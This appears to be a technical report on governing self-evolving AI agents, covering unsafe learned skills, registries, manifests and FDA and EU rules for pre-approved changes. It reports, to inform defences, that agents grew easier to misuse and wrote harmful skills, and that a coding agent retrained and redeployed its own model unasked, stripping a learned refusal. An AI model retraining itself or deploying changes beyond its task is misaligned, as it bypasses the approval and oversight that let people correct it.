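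Two further studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to a few artificial histories. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that, early in learning, agents became easier to misuse, even though all their stored experience came from harmless tasks. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

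Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, followed skills from the task that produced them to later tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including Hermes with its own method. The agents alternated between malicious and harmless tasks, then received new harmless tasks in a session that kept only their skill library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Learning raised success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17, so measuring only success would not have revealed the increase in harm.

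Mao and colleagues then divided control over new skills. One model call rates a skill's risk and marks unsafe passages, and another can only delete or narrow those passages. The system eventually retires a skill if tasks that used it lead to harm. On one agent, these measures lowered the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Restricting the second call to deleting or narrowing text prevents it from adding new dangers, but it could still delete a safeguard by mistake.

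### An agent that retrained its own model

Adding memories and skills does not change the model's weights. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, a coding agent changed the weights too. Irregular used the same model for the coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong.

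Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the cause, retrained it, and replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of itself.

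Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, but less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole update less reliably. In further tests, a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Every service that used the shared model received these changes.

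Irregular recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent's task includes changing the model, and requiring separate evaluation and approval of any model that results. Permission to train and permission to deploy may each be reasonable, but together they let the agent replace a model without anyone approving the replacement. An agent that repairs an application seldom needs to deploy models, and if it lacked that permission, any model it retrained would remain a candidate for deployment. Giving the application its own copy of the model would also keep a bad update from reaching the coding agent.

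### Guardrails that a system learns

Safety components can also come from experience. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check an agent's planned actions. For a money transfer, such a program might check whether the receiving account is known.

EVOLVE divides the work among separate roles. One role identifies the risk and writes a guardrail, another merges it with a similar one from the library, a third runs it in isolation, and an auditor decides whether it may enter the library. The system repairs guardrails that fail the audit. EVOLVE ranked first in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four models. Its F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and missed dangers, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1.

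The audit was necessary because the new guardrails were often faulty. For two of the models, an average of more than 20% of the guardrails contained security vulnerabilities. After auditing, the share fell from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for financial tasks with the other.

Yang and colleagues used language models for both the audit and the vulnerability count behind these figures. The auditor has its own role, but it runs on the same underlying model that writes the guardrails. A flaw that the models tend to overlook could therefore pass the audit and be missing from the count. A conventional code scanner or a person should also check guardrails that protect payments.

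Reusing old guardrails brought little benefit in the one test that isolated it. Without the step that merges new guardrails with old ones, the F1 score fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Merging also carries a risk, because it changes a restriction already in use. The audit checks for ten kinds of coding vulnerability, and a merged guardrail could have none of them and still allow an action the old one blocked. Before replacing the old guardrail, the system should test the merged version on the cases the old one blocked. If the merged version allows any of them, a person should decide whether to use it.

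## What model and skill registries offer

An installer that accepts only approved components needs a catalogue of the exact versions approved, kept outside the agent's control. Software teams have long kept such catalogues, called registries, for trained models. In 2026, cloud companies introduced registries for skills and tools as well.

### Versions and aliases in MLflow

MLflow is open-source software for tracking machine-learning projects. Each registered model in its registry has a unique name, such as `fraud-check`, and a series of versions. MLflow numbers the versions and links each one to the run that produced it, so a maintainer can look up how it was trained. A team can also tag a version, for example with `validation_status: approved`.

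An alias is a name that the team can move from one version to another. A program that loads `fraud-check@champion` gets whichever version has that alias at the time, while `fraud-check/7` always means version 7. If version 8 starts rejecting honest customers, the maintainer can roll back by moving `champion` to version 7 with one command.

The command changes only the registry. According to Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, which documents the data company's hosted version of MLflow, a scheduled job picks up the new champion the next time it runs. A server that runs continuously needs a separate instruction to switch. Until it gets one, version 8 keeps answering requests while the registry shows version 7 as the champion. A log that contains only `@champion` doesn't show which version gave an answer, so each program should look up and record the version number.

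MLflow's registry originally used stages instead of aliases. A team moved each model version into one of four fixed stages, such as Staging or Production, and programs could request "the Production version". MLflow's overview of its open-source edition still mentions stages, but Databricks has replaced them with aliases in its current registry. According to its comparison of the two, it did so because nobody could rename or add stages, and access controls covered only two of the four. A team can now give a model up to ten aliases and choose their names.

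Stages also combined facts that can change separately. "Production" could mean that a version had passed its tests, that it was in use, or that it belonged to a particular environment. Databricks now uses aliases to call a model and tags to label it, and recommends a separate registered model for each environment. Keeping these facts separate suits learned components, because a skill can pass its tests weeks before anyone admits it, and a retired skill may have passed every test.

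### What the new registries store

Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026) list skills and a security scanner for them as generally available since November 6. Encryption of skills with a customer's own keys is still in preview. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, made its Agent Registry generally available on August 31. JFrog, which sells storage for software packages, has a Skills Registry, but its local enforcement works only after customers turn on a preview. MLflow has added a registry for tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, but its guide doesn't give a release status.

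Google's and JFrog's registries store the skill itself. Google Cloud's *Manage skill revisions* defines a revision as an unchangeable snapshot of a skill package, and the registry calculates a hash for each revision. JFrog's *Get Started with the Skills Registry* also says that a version cannot be overwritten, to prevent "silent updates" that could break an agent.

According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, a skill's record contains a name, a description and, optionally, instructions and the location of the package. AWS's *SDK for PHP V3* lists a field for an optional version label but none for a hash. If the record points to a folder and someone changes a script there, the record stays approved. AWS can refresh records of agents and tool servers from their source, but its *Comprehensive registry migration guide* excludes skills from automatic refreshing. A company that uses AWS's approvals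 for skills should therefore add the package's hash to the record and have the installer check it.

### From upload to use

In the July preview of Google's registry, a new revision became active as soon as someone uploaded it. The same standard role allowed a user to upload revisions and choose the default one, so an agent with that role could put its own edits into use. The November release added narrower permissions and organization-wide rules that require scanning. A company should let the agent upload only to a separate area for candidates, and have a release program copy approved revisions into the registry that agents use.

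AWS separates the roles better. A publisher submits a record, and a curator with a different permission approves or rejects it, giving a reason either way. Only approved records appear in searches. A registry can also approve records automatically, but the only documented rule for this is `APPROVE_ALL`. To approve only some classes of change in advance, a company could keep those classes in a separate registry with automatic approval.

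During the preview of AWS Agent Registry, any update returned a record to draft, which InfoQ (2026) described as a burden for teams that update agents often. Caylent, a consultancy that tested the service as a launch partner, explains in *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry* that in the released version an edit creates a new draft while the old approved revision stays available. A slow review therefore no longer removes a working skill from the catalogue, but a dangerous skill also stays there until a curator approves the repair.

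If an administrator has enabled scanning for a repository, JFrog scans each skill before anyone can install it. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* lists what the scanner looks for, including code downloaded from untrusted sources, theft of passwords and hidden instructions to the agent. The registry blocks skills that it rates suspicious or malicious. If scanning isn't enabled, users can install unscanned skills indefinitely. The scanner also isn't designed to detect that a refund skill no longer asks for confirmation.

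Customers with JFrog's Enterprise+ plan can sign a skill when they publish it. The publisher's secret key produces a signature for that exact package, and the installer checks the signature before using the package. A valid signature shows that the package hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. If the agent that wrote the skill can have it signed, the signature is no evidence that anyone reviewed it. The release program should hold the key and sign only after approval. Because signing is optional, the installer also has to reject unsigned packages.

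### Different meanings of "deprecated"

The Google, MLflow and AWS registries all use the status "deprecated", but its effect differs. In Google's registry, a deprecated skill still loads but returns a warning. A deprecated tool server in MLflow also stays accessible. AWS's registry removes the deprecated record from search results, but this doesn't affect an agent that already has the skill.

Google's "disabled" status is the closest match to retirement. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* explains that a request for a disabled skill fails immediately and that a maintainer can enable the skill again. The "decommissioned" status is permanent, and only a deprecated skill can be given it. These statuses apply to the whole skill, so to withdraw one bad revision, the maintainer has to make another revision the default. An agent might still be able to download the bad revision by its identifier.

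MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* sets out which status changes the tool-server registry permits:

| Current status | Permitted next status |
|---|---|
| Draft | Active or deleted |
| Active | Draft or deprecated |
| Deprecated | Active or deleted |

As a useful safeguard, nobody can delete an active version in one step. The reserved alias `latest` is less safe. It normally means the highest-numbered active version, but if no version is active, it means the highest-numbered undeleted version. Suppose version 1 is deprecated, version 2 is active and version 3 is an unfinished draft. If a maintainer finds a fault in version 2 and deprecates it, programs that use `latest` will get the draft. A program in production should use an alias that changes only when a person or an approved release program moves it.

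### When moving one alias back fails

An online shop runs an agent made of a base model, an adapter and three skills. Each of the five parts has its own `champion` alias. The team tested them together in August and again in October, after updating four of them. In the October versions, `find-order` returns amounts in cents instead of dollars, and `pay-refund` takes amounts in cents.

A week later, the maintainer finds that the new `pay-refund` sometimes omits the customer's receipt, and moves its alias back from version 8 to version 7.

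| Part | August | October | After moving one alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter `shop-style` | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Skill `find-order` | 5, reports dollars | 6, reports cents | 6, reports cents |
| Skill `check-policy` | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Skill `pay-refund` | 7, expects dollars | 8, expects cents | 7, expects dollars |
| Tested together | Yes | Yes | No |

For a $45 order, `find-order` now reports 4,500, and `pay-refund` tries to pay $4,500. Each version passed its tests and each alias points to an approved version, so the registry shows nothing wrong. Four parts with two versions each allow 16 combinations, and the team has tested only two of them.

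The remedy is to give the combination its own version. A manifest is a file that lists the exact contents of one tested baseline. The August manifest might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
Manifest 17, approved 3 August 2026
  Base model   shop-base      version 3   hash 4e7a
  Adapter      shop-style     version 4   hash 91c0   scaling 2.0
  Skill        find-order     version 5   hash d25b
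  Skill        check-policy   version 2   hash 07fe
  Skill        pay-refund     version 7   hash b18d
  Software     agent 2.3      settings hash 6a93
  Tests        report 52
  Ledger       includes changes up to entry 2210
```

Only the manifest has a `champion` alias. Moving it from manifest 18 to manifest 17 reverts all four updated parts together. The loader fetches each part by version number, compares its hash with the one in the manifest, and does not start if any hash differs. Manifest 17 still has to pass current tests, because conditions may have changed since August. To keep the new adapter, the team can write manifest 19, which combines it with the older `find-order` and `pay-refund`, and test that combination before moving the alias.

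A single registry may not hold everything on the list. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* limits a compressed skill package to 500 KB, far less than the 35 MB adapter for GPT-3 described earlier. The team would have to keep the adapter in a model registry and the skills elsewhere, and the manifest would connect them. Google's hash of a revision covers the ZIP file, which also stores dates, so packing identical files twice can produce different hashes. The manifest should therefore use the hash of the stored package.

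Old versions also have to remain available. Google prevents users from deleting a skill's default revision. But an administrator could delete `find-order` version 5 after version 6 becomes the default, and manifest 17 would no longer work. Databricks warns that deleting a model is permanent. Before deleting a version, a program should check whether any stored manifest lists it. If a privacy request requires the deletion anyway, the program should mark those manifests as unusable.

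### What registries record and what they leave out

Registries cover a good part of what a maintainer needs to control components, although no single one covers all of it.

| | MLflow models | Google Cloud skills | AWS records | JFrog skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Numbered versions | Revisions with hashes | Name and optional version label | Fixed versions |
| Status | Tags and aliases | Five states for each skill | Approval status with a reason | Scan result |
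| Access control | Through Databricks or another managed service | Roles | Separate permissions to submit and approve | Project permissions and policies |
| Origin | Training run | Location of the uploaded file, if stored with Google | Publisher's description | Optional signed statement |

The training run is the most informative of these records of origin, and it suits adapters well. The record can be incomplete, because on Databricks a training program often has to log its input data explicitly. A skill that an agent wrote has no training run. The equivalent would be a list of the sessions and memory entries that were in the prompt when the model wrote the skill, but the skill registries have no dedicated field for this.

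The registries also have no field for recording which components were derived from which. If an agent merges two skills and uploads the result, Google's registry stores it as a new package with no record of its parents. A team can name the parents in the description or a tag, but the registry won't check the names or find descendants when someone withdraws a parent. MemoRepair left stale items in service when only 0.5% of derivation links were missing, so occasional notes in a description aren't enough.

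Registries also hold little evidence that a component helps. The run linked to an MLflow model can include test scores, but the tag `validation_status: approved` is only a label that anyone with permission to apply tags can add. AWS requires a reason for a status change, but the reason is free text. A clean JFrog scan is evidence that a skill isn't malicious, not that it helps. The team should store a comparison of the system with and without the component as a separate report and put the report's identifier in the registry.

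The documentation for the four registries describes no record of which components a running agent loaded. JFrog counts downloads, but an agent can download a skill once and use it many times or never. AWS logs access to the registry and can detect which agents are running on its own platform, but not which skills are in their prompts. Caylent points out that the registry handles discovery, and the agent uses another route to connect to whatever it finds. Only the agent's own run records, or an independent copy of the messages sent to the model, can show which components it loaded.

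Agent Development Kit's *Google Cloud Skill Registry* describes a preview feature that lets an agent search the registry, download a skill and activate it during a task. Such an agent's active set is every skill it can reach, so another team's upload changes what it can do even if nobody changes the agent itself. A manifest can describe this system only if the loader limits the search to the revisions listed in the manifest.

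### Every entry or periodic baselines

Registries are mostly designed for people who publish finished work at a human pace. At the pace of its experiment, Ratchet would write about 560 skills a day. JFrog's hosted service includes 500 scans a month for accounts with up to 200 seats, so Ratchet would use them up in under a day. Storage is a much smaller problem, since a month of Ratchet's skills would cost less than $5 in AWS's registry at the prices Caylent gives. But no curator could review 560 skills a day, and approving them all automatically would remove the control that the registry is supposed to provide.

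There is still a case for registering every component. Each would have a fixed version and be scanned, and other agents could find it. If the team registers only a weekly baseline, a harmful skill that the agent creates on Tuesday and deletes on Thursday never appears in the registry, even though it may have affected hundreds of customers.

The ledger already covers that case because it receives an entry for every change, and the scanner can check a script when the agent writes it. Registering every memory entry would add little, and thousands of notes about individual users would clutter searches for shared skills. It would also copy personal data into revisions that are designed never to change and that, in Google's registry, normally only an administrator can delete.

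For most systems, it is better to log every change in a ledger and register a manifest whenever the team has tested the whole combination of components. The last line of the manifest links it to the ledger. To reconstruct what was active on Wednesday, a maintainer starts from the previous manifest and applies the ledger entries that follow it, provided the system has kept the components' contents. At 20 changes a day, a weekly manifest replaces 140 registrations with one.

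Some components should be registered individually before the next manifest is due. An adapter should be, because its training run and base model are hard to reconstruct later. So should any skill that other agents or users can load, because a fault in it spreads beyond the agent that wrote it. Its users also need to know what it is called, who owns it and whether it has been withdrawn. A private note about one user's preferred date format can stay in the ledger.

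## Changes approved in advance under medical-device and EU law

A company can usually decide when to test and register a new baseline. But for some products, a regulator or outside assessor first has to approve the system, and the approval covers the version they examined. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. To change the device, the maker generally has to apply again. If a diagnostic system trained a new adapter every month, its maker might have to apply every month.

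US and EU law both let a maker describe future changes in its first application, and the approval then covers those changes too. Engineering standards also allow changes to be approved in advance, but departing from a plan approved under US or EU law may be illegal.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA has explained that the law applies to all types of device, not only those with AI. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the agency's advice for AI, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The advice isn't binding, but the FDA must approve a maker's plan before the maker can use it. A plan has three parts.

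The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends that it contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from new equipment, and improving results for a particular group of patients.

The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and the maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each version were compared only with the previous one and could be one percentage point less sensitive, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing a test. The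 FDA also asks makers that reuse test data how they will avoid fitting the model to it, a problem that also arises with validation gates.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

A change on the list must also be made the way the plan describes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a plan lets the maker retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it but determines the correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan, and so needs a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too. If a maker sells a device that departs from its plan, the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

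*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of *Fibresolve*, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under an authorized plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

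### Automatic and local changes

The maker has to specify whether a person or the software will install each change. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests setting boundaries on what the software may change. The 2026 review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

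Changes may also differ between hospitals or patients. The plan then has to explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labeling at each site should describe the version installed there. In a variant of the ventilator example, the maker follows the plan and installs a retrained model only at the hospitals it suits.

The FDA asks when and how the maker will install updates, how it will check that alarms still work, and how users will learn what changed. For monitoring, it asks how the maker will track harmful events for each update, detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and decide whether to return to an earlier version. These are questions to consider, so the answers can vary widely between devices.

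### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted how many of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) had one. For 72% of these plans, public documents described all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users.

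The use of plans appears to be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The FDA's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for nine of the 34, so any count could be off by a few. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the loss of performance that would trigger retraining. Makers can keep trade secrets out of public documents, so the plans themselves may include these details, but outsiders can't check.

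### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that rank job applicants or assess credit. An online shop's refund agent would normally fall outside this group. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, logging and human oversight.

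Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain there how the system will stay compliant.

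*Recital 128*, an explanatory passage published with the Act, sets a lower threshold by calling for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition in the Act covers only changes that do affect it. The difference matters for an untested adapter, because nobody knows yet whether it affects compliance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be.

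Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's legal duties. If its staff train their own adapter outside the plan, the hospital may therefore have to arrange the new assessment.

The Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose diagnostic software often misses small tumors near the heart, and radiologists who trust it label those scans as normal. An adapter trained on these labels will learn to miss the same tumors. If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its provider to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The provider could ask radiologists to label some scans without seeing the software's answer.

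Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These include events that help identify a risk or a possible substantial modification, so a system that installs its own adapters should presumably log each installation. For most systems, however, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a provider could arguably comply without recording a component's file hashes, sources or test results.

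Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. This minimum is shorter than the eight months between the first and last entries for the `check-eligibility` skill. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it might not record every change to a component.

### What applies at the end of 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to National Law Review, medical devices are among the products with the later date.

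| Rule | Hiring and credit systems | AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of substantial modification | Applies now | Applies now |
| Logging, keeping logs and controlling feedback loops | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | In practice, 2 December 2027 | In practice, 2 August 2028 |

The last row is less certain. The article on new assessments is outside the postponed sections, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the article presumably has nothing to apply to yet.

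Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. A new adapter could therefore bring an old system under the full rules. A plan for future changes might not prevent this, because no assessor will have examined the planned changes under the Act if the system was never assessed under it.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas. These limits could affect the requirements for logging and feedback loops, but not the article on new assessments. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed revising the medical-device rules and the Act's list of product laws.

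Until then, EU makers of diagnostic software have to follow the existing medical-device law. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, outside assessors and companies' quality systems control most changes under that law, which has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification".

### Adding one scanner and retiring another

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumors on chest CT scans. Its base model is frozen, and scanners A and B each have their own adapter. The company wants to add an adapter for a new scanner, C, and retire the one for scanner A.

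In an FDA example that closely parallels the addition, software checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and the plan lets the maker extend the software to new X-ray machines. Once tests show that it performs equivalently on them, the maker can release the update without a new application. A plan for scanner C could likewise specify the scanner's minimum image quality, the number of patients and hospitals in the test, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity.

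The plan would have to cover both the adapter file and the rule that recognizes scans from C and sends them to the new adapter. A faulty rule might send scans from B there too, so the tests should include every scanner. If the company merged the new adapter into the base model, results could change for every scanner, and a plan that described only a separate adapter wouldn't cover the merge.

Retiring A's adapter is harder to classify, because the effect depends on what happens to A's scans. If no hospital uses that scanner any more, the company can probably just document the change. If some still do, the software could refuse the scans and clearly tell radiologists that they have to work without it. If the software instead sent the scans to B's adapter, it might miss tumors without any error message.

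| Step | Under FDA rules | Under the EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Add an adapter for a similar CT scanner, exactly as planned | Within the plan | No new assessment if the documentation covers it |
| Add the adapter, but have one radiologist label the test scans instead of the planned three | Probably a new application | Probably outside the exemption; a new assessment if compliance is affected |
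| Add an adapter for MRI scans, which the plan doesn't mention | New application | New assessment very likely |
| Retire an adapter that no hospital uses | Probably only a record of the change | Probably no new assessment |
| Retire an adapter still in use and send its scans to another | Probably a new application, unless planned and tested | New assessment if unplanned and accuracy falls below the requirements |

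These answers also assume that the company trains and installs the adapter. If the software did so itself, the company would have to state this in its FDA plan and set limits there, such as keeping the adapter out of use until radiologists had labeled enough scans. The EU exemption would apply more easily, because it was written for systems that continue to learn.

### Gaps in the rules

The FDA's list of suitable changes includes adding sources of input but not removing them. The agency does ask how an update will affect existing users, who would include hospitals that still have scanner A. The EU exemption refers to changes in general, so it presumably includes removals. A maker can reduce the uncertainty by listing the adapter's retirement as a planned change with its own conditions. These could be 90 days without a scan from A, notice to every hospital, and software that rejects A's scans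 instead of sending them to another adapter.

The FDA recommends that the impact assessment cover the cumulative effect of the permitted changes, and that the maker plan to test the whole device after each change and after all of them together. But it doesn't specify which combinations of only some changes need tests, and there could be many if each hospital adopts its own selection of local changes. The EU exemption has no separate rule for combinations, although a provider still has to explain how the system will remain compliant. In both cases, the maker could limit the plan to a short list of tested manifests.

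The FDA leaves a similar gap on rollback. It asks whether the maker has criteria for returning to a previous version, but not whether that version must first pass current tests. An old version of the tumor software might not recognize scans from C, so the plan should require those tests.

Skills fit these plans less well than adapters. The FDA wrote many of its recommendations for models that makers retrain, and it expects the planned changes to be specific and testable. A company can describe an adapter for CT scanners, within certain limits, years before training it, but it can't describe in advance every procedure that an agent might find useful. It could seek approval for a narrow class of skills, such as new layouts for a report, and keep any other skill out of the medical function until it has been assessed.
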